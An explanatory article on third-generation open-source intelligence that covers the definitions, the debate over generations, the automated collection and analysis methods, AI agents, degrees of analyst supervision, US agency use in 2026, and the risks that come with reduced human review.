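# Third-generation open-source intelligence: automation, analyst supervision and the risks

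## What open-source intelligence is and where the idea of a third generation comes from

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is intelligence produced from publicly available information, such as newspapers, broadcasts, company records, commercial satellite pictures and social media posts. The term is unrelated to open-source software. Intelligence agencies, police forces, companies, journalists, human rights lawyers and volunteers all use OSINT. In "third-generation OSINT", a newer form of the work, machine learning does much of the collecting and analysing that analysts used to direct. Machine learning software picks up patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Writers on the subject say the shift to machine learning risks weaker supervision by analysts, errors that spread, unclear accountability and wider surveillance.

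The usual definition of OSINT comes from the U.S. Congress's *109th Congress Public Law 163*, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2006. Congress described it as intelligence that is "produced from publicly available information" and that reaches the right people in time to meet a "specific intelligence requirement", meaning a particular question someone needs answered. The definition appears among the findings that introduce an order to the Secretary of Defense to write an OSINT strategy, and it places no limits on the practice.

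The definition separates intelligence from information. *The rise of open-source intelligence* (Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi, 2025) gives the example of photographs of destroyed tanks from the war in Ukraine. Someone who reposts such a photograph and notes its source has passed on open-source information. It becomes OSINT when someone checks where the photograph came from, works out what it means for the wider war and gets the result to people who need it.

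The meaning of "publicly available" is less settled. In 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, published a strategy that defines OSINT as intelligence from "publicly or commercially available information" (quoted in Hoffman and Fuller, 2025, *Rebranding second-generation open-source intelligence*). The newer phrase expressly includes data that companies sell. The strategy runs through 2026, and The Record, in *ODNI releases new open-source intelligence strategy with limited details*, described a six-page unclassified text with few details. The use of stolen data is also disputed. Some scholars make legality part of the definition, but Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi point out that practitioners often work with material that others released without permission.

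### From a question to an answer

Practitioners describe open-source intelligence work as a cycle. Ghioni, Taddeo and Floridi (2023) list six stages in *Open source intelligence and AI*, taken from a US Department of Defense publication: direction, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and feedback. Williams and Blum (2018) list four in *Defining Second Generation Open Source Intelligence (OSINT) for the Defense Enterprise*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation: collection, processing, exploitation and production. Their version leaves out the question at the start (direction) and the customer's response at the end (feedback).

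One of their examples shows what the stages involve. In 2016 Christiaan Triebert, writing for the investigative group Bellingcat, reconstructed an attack on a convoy of alleged Islamic State vehicles near Fallujah in Iraq. An analyst starting on the same case would begin with direction, which means setting a question, such as where the vehicles were when they came under fire. Collection means gathering the footage that the international coalition and the Iraqi Ministry of Defence each released, along with official statements and press reports. In processing, the analyst translates the statements, notes the origin of each clip and matches roads or buildings in the footage to a map. Analysis means checking whether two clips show the same stretch of road and whether the statements fit the footage. Triebert cross-referenced the locations with the statements and reports and put the results on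 a map. Dissemination means giving such a map to the person who asked the question. That person's reply, perhaps a request to look for a second convoy, is feedback and starts the cycle again.

### How much of intelligence is open-source

Articles about OSINT often open with a large percentage. Ghioni and colleagues write in their abstract that OSINT makes up 80 to 90 percent of the intelligence activities of Western police and intelligence services, and in their introduction that it makes up 70 to 90 percent of intelligence material. Activities and material are not the same, and neither figure comes from a count of their own. For the second, they cite both the intelligence scholar Hulnick and Ünver's *Digital Open Source Intelligence and International Security* (2018). Ünver did not do a count either. On the cited page, he quotes an 80 percent estimate by Allen Dulles, later head of the CIA,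 and adds that NATO and Hulnick repeat it. He then gives a figure of "at least 90%", which he attributes through a handbook to the European police agency Europol, three European defence ministries and the US Defense Intelligence Agency.

In a chapter of Hobbs, Moran and Salisbury's *Open Source Intelligence in the Twenty-First Century*, Stevyn Gibson traces the 80 percent figure to nine hastily written pages of testimony that Dulles gave to a Senate committee on 25 April 1947. Dulles estimated that a proper analysis of what could be had openly "would supply us with over 80 percent" of the information that national policy required. He also had a broader range of sources in mind than people do now. Besides the press and radio, his overt channels included diplomats, military attachés and Americans doing business abroad, much of whose reporting would never have been public. Later retellings turned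 his guess about what open sources could provide into a statement about what they did provide. Friedman (2005), for example, writes that Dulles acknowledged to a congressional committee that more than 80 percent of intelligence "is obtained from open sources".

Gibson complains that nobody says what the 80 percent is a percentage of. It could be paragraphs in a finished report, arrests, or policies that worked. Drawing on Joseph Markowitz, he suspects that much of the agreement is circular, with officials repeating Dulles until the number became conventional wisdom. He finds only one estimate that may have had a method behind it, from the US government's Community Open Source Program. In the mid-1990s, the program put the contribution of open sources at about 40 percent overall, ranging from 10 percent on secret matters in closed countries to 90 percent in international economics.

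Other estimates of the open-source share vary just as widely. Mercado (2005), in *Reexamining the Distinction Between Open Information and Secrets*, a CIA analyst's case for spending more on open sources, mentions surveys that put it anywhere from 35 to 95 percent. Ollári (2025), in *A technológiai szingularitás és az OSINT*, a Hungarian article on OSINT and the technological singularity, repeats the wartime codebreaker Harry Hinsley's recollection that three-fifths of the intelligence reports produced in Britain's Ministry of Economic Warfare rested on open sources. Hoffman and Fuller give 80 to 90 percent for the present, against about 20 percent for American intelligence on the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The 20 percent figure seems at odds with Hulnick's view, as Gibson reports it, that open sources could have supplied 80 percent of American Cold War analysis. The two figures probably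 measure different things, although the agencies may instead have ignored most of the open material available. The share clearly varies with the subject, and no overall figure is reliable.

### Three generations, the last with a question mark

Williams and Blum wrote for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, mainly to define the second generation of open-source intelligence. They identify the first with the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, a US government office that dates from 1941 and began by listening to Axis radio. Its staff translated foreign media, and other analysts could generally put the translations straight into finished reports.

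Williams and Blum date the second generation from 2005, when the US agencies replaced the older service with the Open Source Center, and YouTube and the facebook.com address went live. Twitter followed early in 2006. Ordinary people were now publishing their opinions, photographs and social ties, and analysts needed technical skill to find, check and interpret this material. Algorithms already did some of the interpretation. Williams and Blum describe a system by Cheng, Caverlee and Lee that estimated where Twitter users lived from their tweets. Among users with at least 1,000 tweets, it placed 51 percent within 100 miles of their real location.

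The third generation takes up about two pages near the end, under a heading that is itself a question. Williams and Blum set it beside the other two in a chart, whose entries are these:

| | First generation | Second generation | Third generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on | Translation expertise | Technical expertise | Machine learning and automated reasoning |
| Access | Often physical | Virtual | Denied by pervasive encryption |
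| Rhythm | Regular publications cycle | Constant acquisition | No entry |
| Focus | Analysis and dissemination | Exploitation and production | "Collection and dissemination?" |
| Organisation | Foreign Broadcast Information Service | Open Source Center | No entry |
| Starting date | No entry | 2005 | "2016? 2020?" |

Williams and Blum arrived at the third generation by analogy. The second generation had grown out of "Web 2.0", the web of user-generated content, so they asked what "Web 3.0" might bring. Technology writers had been predicting for more than a decade that it would involve machine processing of data, machine learning and automated reasoning. Williams and Blum also had a practical argument. By 2015 people were uploading 300 hours of video to YouTube every minute, and live broadcasting was spreading. An agency that wanted to follow events through such video as they happened would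 need computers to analyze it.

Besides automation, they discussed augmented reality, the prediction of individual behaviour from public data, and encryption, which works against the other trends by taking material out of public view. They left open whether information that people had once posted openly would still count as OSINT if they began to encrypt it, or would pass to the National Security Agency, which intercepts and decodes signals. Machine learning does not clearly separate the generations in their account, because their introduction lists it, together with automated reasoning, among the methods already expanding what agencies could process in 2018.

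Williams and Blum expected machine learning to take over some of the slow work of collection and processing, but they wrote that skilled analysts "will still be needed to create compelling narratives from their data". They also thought it would remain critical for analysts to help decide how pieces of information fit together. These predictions were informed speculation based on published and declassified documents, and they wrote that a fuller study would need data from practitioners.

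### Where the analyst's supervision enters

Five years later, Ghioni and colleagues gave the third generation its present meaning in a review of 571 publications on OSINT. They foresee a form of OSINT "more dependent on computer algorithms and automated reasoning than on the analyst's supervision", citing the two pages of Williams and Blum's report that contain the chart and the start of the discussion around it. Williams and Blum mention automated reasoning on those pages, but Ghioni and colleagues added the contrast with analyst supervision. Elsewhere in the report, Williams and Blum expect analysts to keep a central role.

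Open-source intelligence can become more automated without becoming less supervised. An agency could automate nearly all of its collection and still have an analyst check each conclusion against the original source, while another could run a simple keyword search and check nothing. Automation may still reduce supervision in practice, because a person sees fewer of the steps when software chooses what to collect and draws the first conclusions. Ghioni and colleagues also write that some of the more advanced analysis tools need little or no supervision, and they connect this with worries about oversight and privacy. The definition cannot settle whether supervision falls as automation rises, so that has to be studied in particular tools and workplaces.

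"Supervision" here means the analyst's own checks on the material a machine collects and the results it produces. Outside oversight is review by a court, a parliamentary committee, a regulator or an auditor. An office can have either without much of the other.

### Objections to counting generations

Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi think that OSINT has evolved gradually. They surveyed more than 100 publications and then tested their findings with a panel of 15 security experts in May 2024. They note that decision-makers in Renaissance Venice already used open sources, and that the main difficulties practitioners face today (too much information, unreliable sources, legal and ethical limits) have long been familiar in other intelligence work. They criticize people who call OSINT a revolution because they think these people confuse having a great deal of open data with producing intelligence,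 which takes expertise, coordination and money. They call Williams and Blum's talk of a new phase "more measured", so they disagree with the RAND scheme less than it first appears.

Hoffman and Fuller also divide OSINT into generations, but they count only two. Their second generation runs from the 1990s, rather than 2005, to the present, and includes artificial intelligence, cloud computing and big data. By their count, an agency that uses an AI system to process the social media data it collects in 2025 is still doing second-generation OSINT. They also cite work by the historian Block that undermines the usual starting point for OSINT. Block found methodical use of open sources in Germany and the Netherlands around the First World War, and in the American Civil War, when both sides gathered information from newspapers.

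Ollári numbers the generations differently again. OSINT 1.0 predates writing, 2.0 began with writing, 3.0 with radio and other electronic broadcasting, and 4.0 with the internet. The listeners of 1941, whom RAND places in the first generation, therefore belong to Ollári's third. Ollári asks whether artificial intelligence, combined with faster mobile networks and connected devices, will bring a 5.0 or only make 4.0 more refined and efficient.

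Much of this disagreement comes from defining generations by different criteria. Williams and Blum place their first boundary at the arrival of new sources, the internet and social media, and their second mainly at a change in who or what does the work. If generations are defined by sources, there is little reason to declare a third, because software processes largely the same websites and posts that analysts read before. The division of labour between analysts and software is a stronger basis for one, but it gives no obvious start date, since software has taken over the stages of the cycle unevenly and in some places hardly at all.

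### The terms that came with newer software

The systems that now do much of this work are newer than the RAND report. A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and can read, summarise, draw inferences and write. The US Open Source Enterprise, the successor to the Open Source Center, has a tool named OSIRIS that applies generative AI, which produces new text or images, to a wide range of open-source material. According to the CIA's *A Roundtable Debate About OSINT*, OSIRIS reached initial operational capability in 2023. An AI agent is an LLM that chooses and uses tools, such as a search engine or a mapping service, over many steps to reach a goal. By July 2026 there was enough research on generative AI and AI agents for a review of both, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026).

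A hallucination is a statement that a model makes but its sources do not support. For example, an LLM summarising the reports from Fallujah might give a number of destroyed vehicles that appears in none of them.

Researchers usually report two figures for tools that sort or flag material. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the tool flags. Suppose software searches thousands of videos for footage of the convoy. Eighty videos show it, and the software flags 50 videos, of which 40 are correct. Its precision is 40 out of 50, or 80 percent, and its recall is 40 out of 80, or 50 percent. An analyst who looks only at the flagged videos can find the ten mistakes but not the 40 clips that the software missed.

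## How automated collection and analysis work

An automated system divides the intelligence cycle among several programs, each using the previous one's output. One program fetches pages and posts. Others pick out names and places, match records that concern the same company or person, map the links between them and draft a summary. An early mistake can pass through every later step unnoticed. For instance, if the software wrongly merges two accounts, the resulting network diagram will look as neat as a correct one.

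Williams and Blum still give a useful account of how most of these stages worked before LLMs. They described methods instead of products because the products changed too fast for any list to stay current.

### Collecting the material

Software collects public material mainly through crawlers and application programming interfaces (APIs). A crawler opens web pages much as a browser does, saves their text and pictures, and follows their links to further pages. It can read almost any open page, but it may stop working when a site changes its layout. An API lets other people's programs request a company's data, such as all public posts containing a given word. The data arrive in a regular format, but the company decides how much to release, at what price and for how long. Topsy, which had indexed every public tweet since 2006 and offered free searches, went offline without warning in December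 2015, two years after Apple bought it. The tweets were still online, but anyone who had relied on Topsy to search them had to find another way to do so.

Many offices buy their data from aggregators, companies that gather posts from several platforms and resell them. Williams and Blum warn that aggregators often supply only a fraction of a platform's posts, or only those from a certain period, and that they favour American platforms over the local ones that intelligence agencies may care about more. Some vendors sell composite data sets, which merge material from several sources into one searchable collection, and a buyer may not know exactly what they contain. An analyst who searches one for a group's posts and finds nothing cannot tell whether the group posted nothing or the vendor never collected its posts.

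An automated OSINT tool sends one query to many sources at once and combines the results. The analyst does not have to open each source in turn, but the vendor has already chosen which sources the tool searches.

### Reading the text

Older text analysis relied heavily on counting. A program counted how often each word occurred in a text and compared the results with a large reference collection to see what was distinctive about the writer. Researchers at Arizona State University used this method to find signs of Ronald Reagan's cognitive decline that predated his Alzheimer's diagnosis. Another method, collocation, looks for words that often occur near each other, typically within five words. Baker and colleagues, whose work Williams and Blum describe, found that "immigrant", "migrant", "refugee" and "asylum seeker" shared many neighbouring words in the British press, which suggested that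 newspapers were linking the four ideas in readers' minds. The more advanced methods need a large reference collection in the right language, and in 2018 many languages had none.

Developers train a classifier on examples that people have labelled, and it then sorts new texts into the same categories, such as "threat" and "no threat". A related program, a named entity recogniser, marks the names of people, organisations and places. Both have fixed categories, so if an analyst wants a new one, someone has to label new examples and train the program again.

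With an LLM, the analyst can describe the new category in a sentence. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), a test of LLMs on security analysts' work, lists some of the tasks researchers have given LLMs: deciding whether social media posts point to a cyber threat, extracting names from technical reports, and translating or summarising foreign news. The same model can do all of these, although its accuracy varies a good deal between tasks.

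### Deciding which records belong together

Suppose a company register lists Tarn Valley Pumps Ltd, an invented manufacturer, at an address in Leeds. A trade directory lists "T.V. Pumps, Leeds", and a social media account uses the name "Tarn Valley Pumps" but gives no address. Entity resolution is the step that determines whether these three records refer to the same company.

Comparing every record with every other soon becomes impractical, since 10,000 records make nearly 50 million pairs. Software usually begins by discarding pairs that don't share an obvious feature, such as a postcode or the first letters of a name. It then compares the remaining pairs field by field and gives each pair a score. A match on something rare should count for more than a match on something common, so a shared website should raise the score more than a shared city. The software merges pairs that score above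 a threshold and keeps the rest separate, though some systems send borderline cases to a person.

With a low threshold the program will merge unrelated companies, and with a high one it will treat a single company as several. In the terms used for flagging tools, lowering the threshold tends to raise recall and reduce precision. Whoever sets the threshold has to judge which mistake does more harm, and that person is often a developer who has never seen the analyst's question.

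### Mapping the connections

Once the records are in order, software can draw them as a network. Each account or company is a node, and a line joins two nodes that have recorded contact, such as a public reply. Analysts use measures such as degree and betweenness to pick out nodes that may matter. A node's degree is the number of lines attached to it. Its betweenness measures how often it lies on the shortest route between two other nodes.

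Williams and Blum illustrate these ideas with five nodes in a row, A–B–C–D–E. To work out the betweenness of C, take every pair of other nodes and ask whether the shortest route between them runs through C. It does for A and D, A and E, B and D, and B and E, so C scores 4. The full results are:

| Node | Degree | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 |

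B, C and D have the same degree, but C has the highest betweenness. If messages travelled only along these lines, C could hold back or alter anything passing between the two halves of the row. Analysts therefore use betweenness to look for influential people in a network.

The scores depend heavily on the data being complete. If A and E also exchange private messages, which a collector of public posts cannot see, the true network is a ring of five and every node, including C, has a betweenness of 1. A mistake in entity resolution can distort the scores even more. If the software wrongly treats A and E as one account, the row becomes a ring of four, with two equally short routes between each opposite pair. Each node on those routes gets half a point, so C's score falls from 4 to 0.5.

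### Working out where something happened

The simplest evidence of location is a geotag, the latitude and longitude that a phone attaches to a picture or post. Geotagged posts from the 2011 protests in Cairo, plotted over time, could show people moving towards Tahrir Square from the surrounding streets. Without a geotag, the evidence has to come from landmarks, as in the Fallujah case, or from what an author writes about, such as local sports teams or universities.

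These methods produce evidence of very different strength, yet a map may show all their results as the same kind of dot. A geotag usually records where a phone was, while an estimate based on someone's writing may only show which city the person cares about. Williams and Blum point out that the difference matters when an agency wants to know the mood inside a country, because the writers may be members of a diaspora who live elsewhere. A careful system records the method and its margin of error with each dot.

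### Drafting the report

LLMs now do much of the drafting. In a common method called retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to a question, then gives the model both the passages and the question. The model can cite the passages, and the analyst can check them. OSIRIS summarizes open-source material, and all 18 US intelligence agencies now use it, according to the trade-press article *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC* (Collins, 2026).

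A draft with citations is not yet finished intelligence. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* defines a verified product as one in which a reader can trace every claim to a source, the stated confidence fits the evidence, the text shows where sources disagree, and an analyst has looked for errors and planted material. None of the studies it reviews shows an LLM system meeting all of these requirements. The review also notes that an office sending questions to a commercial model over the internet reveals to another company what it is investigating, so some researchers recommend models that run on the office's own machines.

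### What agents changed

In the older arrangement, a person or a human-written script passed the results of each stage to the next. An analyst might run a search, put the results through a classifier and use the output to decide what to search for next. An AI agent can make that decision itself, as well as write the query, pick a tool and read the results.

Many agents follow a pattern that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) named ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". The model alternates between thoughts (written reasoning), actions (such as searches) and observations (whatever the actions return). It chooses each action based on a context, *c*, which holds everything it has done and observed so far. An ordinary agent chooses from a set of actions, *A*, that affect the outside world. ReAct enlarges the set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is anything the model can write in language. A thought has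 no effect outside the model, but it is added to the context and so influences the next choice.

For questions about facts, the model could take three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a word on that page, or finish with an answer. The model therefore decided when it had enough evidence. In some tests, a run that had not produced an answer within a fixed limit of five or seven steps was cut off, and the system fell back on another method. In a sample of wrong answers on one set of questions, 23 percent were traced to searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering. Another 47 percent came from faulty reasoning, including cases where the model kept repeating the same steps. Models have improved greatly since 2022, so these percentages are a poor guide to current agents, but an agent's next search still depends on the results of the last one.

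Yao and colleagues also thought the pattern would make models easier to supervise, because a person can read the thoughts and edit one during a run to change what the agent does next. However, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found, in experiments that included a text-based household game, that the gains came from how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task, not from mixing reasoning with action. If a model's written reasoning contributes less to its success than it appears to, an analyst should not assume that the thoughts explain the answer. The log's list of queries and pages is firmer evidence because it records what the agent did.

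Researchers have since built the loop into open-source intelligence systems. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* describes one by Palmieri that connects an LLM to a link-mapping program, a malware-checking service and search engines for internet-connected devices. Another, by Shen and colleagues at Tsinghua University, extracts names after each search and stores them in a knowledge graph, a database of statements such as "company X owns website Y". A name found in one search can lead to the next. Before it finishes, the system compares its answer with the graph. This can catch a contradiction, but if the graph already contains a false statement, the comparison may only confirm it.

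### One question, three set-ups

Suppose a purchasing office receives an offer from a social media account called Tarn Valley Pumps and asks an analyst whether the account belongs to the company Tarn Valley Pumps Ltd. The account actually belongs to an independent dealer that sells the company's pumps and uses its logo.

An analyst with only a browser starts with the official register to confirm the company's full name and address. She then finds the company's website, which links to a different account. Because the company controls its own website, she trusts that link more than the logo on the account in question. She looks at a few of that account's posts, sees that they send buyers to a dealer's shop, and answers no. She saves the register entry, the website and one of the posts. She also opens a trade directory and dismisses it as out of date, but does not write that down.

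The analyst types the company's name into an automated tool, which queries 40 sources. It returns one profile that contains the register entry, the website and the dealer's account, with a match score of 0.91. The names, logos and product descriptions agree, which is enough to clear the threshold. The tool does not check which account the company's website links to. If the analyst accepts the profile, she will give the wrong answer. She may find the mistake if she opens the records behind the profile.

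An agent receives the question as the office wrote it. It queries the register, reads the entry and writes that it should look for pages connecting the company to the account. Its next search returns the trade directory, which lists the account as the company's. The agent notes that the directory and the account's profile agree, and answers yes. It has missed that the directory copied its entry from the profile, so the directory is not independent confirmation. On another run it might have opened the company's website and got the answer right.

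| | Analyst with a browser | Analyst with an automated tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the sources? | The analyst, one at a time | The vendor, in advance, though the analyst can add more | The agent, from those its developer has made available |
| Who judges their reliability? | The analyst | The matching software, then the analyst if she opens the records | The agent, then the analyst if she checks the sources |
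| Who decides to stop? | The analyst | The tool stops when its sources have replied, and the analyst decides whether to continue | The agent, unless it reaches a limit |
| What record remains? | Saved pages, notes and browser history | The query, the results and the score, often without the reasons for the score | Queries, pages and written reasoning, if the system keeps a log |

The agent may leave the best record of the three. Anyone reading its log would see within a minute or two that it never opened the company's website, whereas the first analyst's reasons for rejecting the directory are lost. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, similarly argues that the explanations analysts considered and the biases they weighed are usually left out of the finished report, and that well-designed AI tools could record them. But someone has to read the log, because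 the agent's answer on its own is a clear yes with two citations.

### Four degrees of analyst supervision

The same agent could have answered the question under much closer supervision. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without its user's involvement. They treat this as a choice separate from the agent's ability, so a very capable agent may still have to ask before every step, and a simple one can run unattended. They distinguish five levels by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these roles and traces such scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea machines remotely.

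In open-source intelligence, these arrangements can usefully be grouped into four degrees of supervision, based on when the analyst steps in.

An analyst who **directs each step** chooses the source, reads the result and decides what to do next, perhaps with software suggesting queries or summarising pages. This covers the operator's role and much of the collaborator's. In the pump example, the analyst would send the agent to the company's website herself.

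In plan approval, the agent lists the steps it intends to take and the analyst changes the list before the work begins. She would probably notice that the website was missing, but she would not learn from the plan that the agent later mistook a copied directory entry for independent evidence. The consultant's role is similar, although Feng and colleagues also expect the agent to keep asking for advice during the work, for instance on whether its references are reliable.

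**Reviewing the output.** At this degree of supervision, the agent works alone and the analyst accepts, corrects or rejects what it produces. Some reviews are much more thorough than others. One analyst may open every source and read the log, while another may only check that the conclusion sounds reasonable.

**Receiving alerts only.** The system runs continuously and alerts the analyst when something meets a set condition. It might watch for new accounts that use the company's name and report those with a high match score. As with the flagged videos of the convoy, the analyst never sees what the system does not report. This is close to the observer's role. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) has a comparable level on its scale, "human off the loop", at which the AI acts and informs a person afterwards.

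The approver's role does not fit neatly into any one of these, because the agent asks for permission only in situations someone has marked as risky. An office might let an agent read public pages freely but require it to ask before contacting anyone, so supervision can differ between actions within a single task.

Close supervision takes time. If an office handles 200 questions a day and an agent takes 40 steps on each, approving every step at 30 seconds apiece would take almost 67 hours a day, or the full shifts of more than eight analysts. Spending five minutes on each finished answer would take less than 17 hours. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that people cannot approve every action as agents' tasks grow longer. It recommends a mix of approval at set points, continuous monitoring, review in batches and help from other AI systems,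 with closer checks on actions that are risky or hard to reverse. It would let developers relax the approvals once an agent has proved reliable.

### What agencies describe in 2026

Public statements by US agencies mostly describe the third degree, review of the output, though few explain what the reviewer does. In April 2026 GovExec (2026) reported a speech by Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, about the AI "coworkers" the agency wants to build into its analysts' software. Ellis said that this AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but will help to draft key judgments, edit text and compare drafts with the agency's professional standards. People would remain part of the process. He also said that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Key judgments state a report's conclusions, so drafting them is fairly close to thinking, and how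 much of that thinking analysts still do depends largely on how freely they rewrite the drafts.

According to its 2024 inventory of AI uses, the Department of Homeland Security allows staff to use commercial chatbots to write first drafts "that a human would subsequently review" and to research and synthesise open-source information (DHS, 2025). The entry does not explicitly extend this review to the research, where a mistake may be harder to see because the reader has no earlier version to compare it with.

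Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that the 2025 inventory also includes open-source and social media analysis among the department's law enforcement uses. Federal rules count a use as "high impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. This test depends on how much a decision relies on the output, so a use can meet it even if an analyst reviews the output. Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that the department nevertheless excluded some tools from an earlier "rights-impacting" category because a person reviews their output.

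One of the border agency's tools, Babel, collects and analyses open-source and social media content about particular travellers. Immigration Impact, an immigration news site, describes it as a supplement to manual review that uses AI for translation, image recognition and text detection. The site also says the tool sometimes reduces the need for additional screening. In those cases, the software affects which travellers officers examine more closely, as well as what information they see about them.

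Products differ in how much autonomy they have. Feng and colleagues place "copilot" assistants, which wait for the user to call on them, at their lowest level of autonomy, and OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent released in 2025, one level higher. Developers of open-source intelligence agents have built prototypes with more autonomy, and their critics want them to restore human involvement. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, a review, discusses a proposal by Mukhopadhyay and Luther to make an agent stop at checkpoints until a person confirms or overrules its decision. The review recommends that LLMs help with collection and sorting while analysts remain responsible for verification and reporting. It found no study of an agentic system that had tested whether human review worked.

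*Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes replacing the sequence of stages with a system in which collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time and adjust to one another, with people and AI working together. Such a system might never produce a finished draft for an analyst to approve, so its designers would have to decide which findings could go straight to a customer and which a person had to review first.

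## Arguments about what is lost when analysts supervise less

Ghioni and colleagues took the idea of a third generation from Williams and Blum and brought together many of the arguments for worrying about it. Their review covers other scholars' work and adds several predictions. It does not measure how often automated systems fail, so each argument depends on its reasoning and any later evidence.

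### How the review chose its literature

The team searched Google Scholar and Scopus for publications with "open source intelligence", "open source information" or either abbreviation in the title. This returned 1,027 entries, of which 571 remained after the team removed duplicates, master's theses, conference talks and unrelated papers. The team then used keywords in the titles, abstracts and journal names to sort these into 255 practitioner papers on tools and techniques, 69 papers on governance, ethics, law or society, and 247 others about intelligence as a discipline. The review concentrates on the 69 papers, about 12 percent of the total.

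That share is rough, partly because the team took out the practitioner papers first, using title words that included "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "automated" and "machine learning". An article on the ethics of automated OSINT could therefore have been grouped with the software papers. A software paper could also have been misclassified as ethical or social, since "environment", "education" and "narrative" counted as signs of that category. Ghioni and colleagues inspected the results and corrected what they describe as a small fraction of misplaced papers.

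It matters more that the review was submitted in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of its discussion of AI appears under the heading of future research.

### Why software can be hard to check

An analyst who cannot see how software reached a result may not know what to check. On this problem, Ghioni and colleagues rely on Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article about systems such as spam filters, credit scoring and search engines. Burrell attributes opacity to secrecy, a lack of technical knowledge, and the nature and scale of machine learning.

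All three could affect the analyst who received a profile of Tarn Valley Pumps with a match score of 0.91. The vendor may refuse to explain the score because the method is a trade secret. Even if the vendor published the code, she probably couldn't read it. The vendor's own engineers may be unable to explain the score usefully if the program learned thousands of numerical weights from examples.

The proposed remedies differ accordingly. Trusted outsiders could review secret code, and better teaching could help users and regulators understand it. For machine learning, researchers have suggested tools that simplify the data or plot the relationships between the main variables. Ghioni and colleagues also consider having investigators publish their algorithms, data and judgements about which sources are reliable, in the spirit of open-source software. They think this is extremely unlikely, because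 most investigations are so secretive, and possibly harmful, because an adversary could exploit what a government published.

Opacity matters less when the analyst can check the answer another way. She can open the company's website and see which account it links to without understanding the matching program. But she may have no other way to check a score for how dangerous someone is, or to notice that the software has left something out. Automated tools return only the matches they rank as significant, and according to the review, a crucial detail may be lost altogether. Reading a random sample of the rejected material might recover that detail, whereas an explanation of the algorithm would not.

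Bias that runs through all of a model's answers is also hard to notice. According to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, Kobayashi and Yamaguchi found that political and ideological bias in LLMs carries over into intelligence products, and that standard measures of language quality do not detect it.

### What analysts did with only a browser

Any loss of supervision has to be compared with how people worked before. For *Investigating People* (2014), McKeown, Maxwell and colleagues interviewed an executive and two analysts at a company that investigates individuals for clients. Both analysts had spent 30 years in the police. They worked with a web browser and a text editor, and neither used a tool that automated searches.

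One analyst accepted most information at face value unless something made it suspicious, while the other doubted everything until a second source supported it. The first looked at tens of results per query and the second sometimes at hundreds. Neither had a clear rule for when to stop, apart from a rough limit of eight hours when a case was making no progress.

Ghioni and colleagues cite this study when they write that such differences can make some analysts significantly more accurate than others. That is plausible, but McKeown and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and two former police officers at one firm are too few to represent a profession. The study does show that a human check can mean quite different things, even within one office.

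The company kept no log of queries or pages visited, and the report included only sources that contained something relevant. A supervisor therefore could not have found out what an analyst had looked at and dismissed. Software that logs every step has an advantage here.

One benefit of human inconsistency, though, is that two analysts with different habits will sometimes disagree about a source, which gives them a reason to look again. Twenty offices that use the same model may all make the same mistake and be reassured by their agreement.

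Dekens (2026), in *Understanding automated OSINT tools, OSINT legal framework, OSINT governance, lawful OSINT*, objects to contrasting manual with automated work. Dekens, a practitioner, writes about public bodies that let investigators use Google but forbid dedicated OSINT tools because those are "automated". Google, online maps and reverse image search are also automated. A search engine determines what is indexed and ranks the results before the investigator sees them. Dekens thinks an organisation should ask how a tool works, which data it draws on, what difference the scale of the search makes and whether its managers could justify the method.

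He adds that manual research also carries risks. The search engine receives the query, and a platform may see the investigator's network address and account. Ten people working by hand may save ten slightly different sets of material in notes, spreadsheets and emails, some without a source or a date. A well-configured tool can record what someone searched for, when and why, and delete material on schedule.

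Dekens makes a good case against a blanket ban, but he does not show that automated analysis needs no more supervision than a web search, and his own question about scale allows for the possibility that it needs more. Their outputs also differ. An investigator using a search engine gets a list of pages and decides whether two of them concern the same person, while a tool that merges the pages into one profile does that matching automatically.

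### Errors that feed later stages

In the post *Responsible Data Concerns with Open Source Intelligence*, Hu (2016) listed reliance on automated analysis among five ethical concerns. Hu had helped found Omelas, an organisation that mapped networks of people vulnerable to radicalisation, and worried about matching an online alias to the wrong person. Hu asked how far an analyst should rely on algorithms but did not offer an answer.

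Suppose a system has five stages: collecting posts, reading them, matching identities, mapping connections and drafting a report. Each is right 95 percent of the time, and an error at one stage makes errors at the others no more or less likely. The chance that all five are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77.

Of 100 reports, about 77 would contain no errors, 20 would contain an error from one stage, and two or three would contain errors from several. A component that looks very reliable in a test can therefore be part of a system that makes errors in almost a quarter of its reports.

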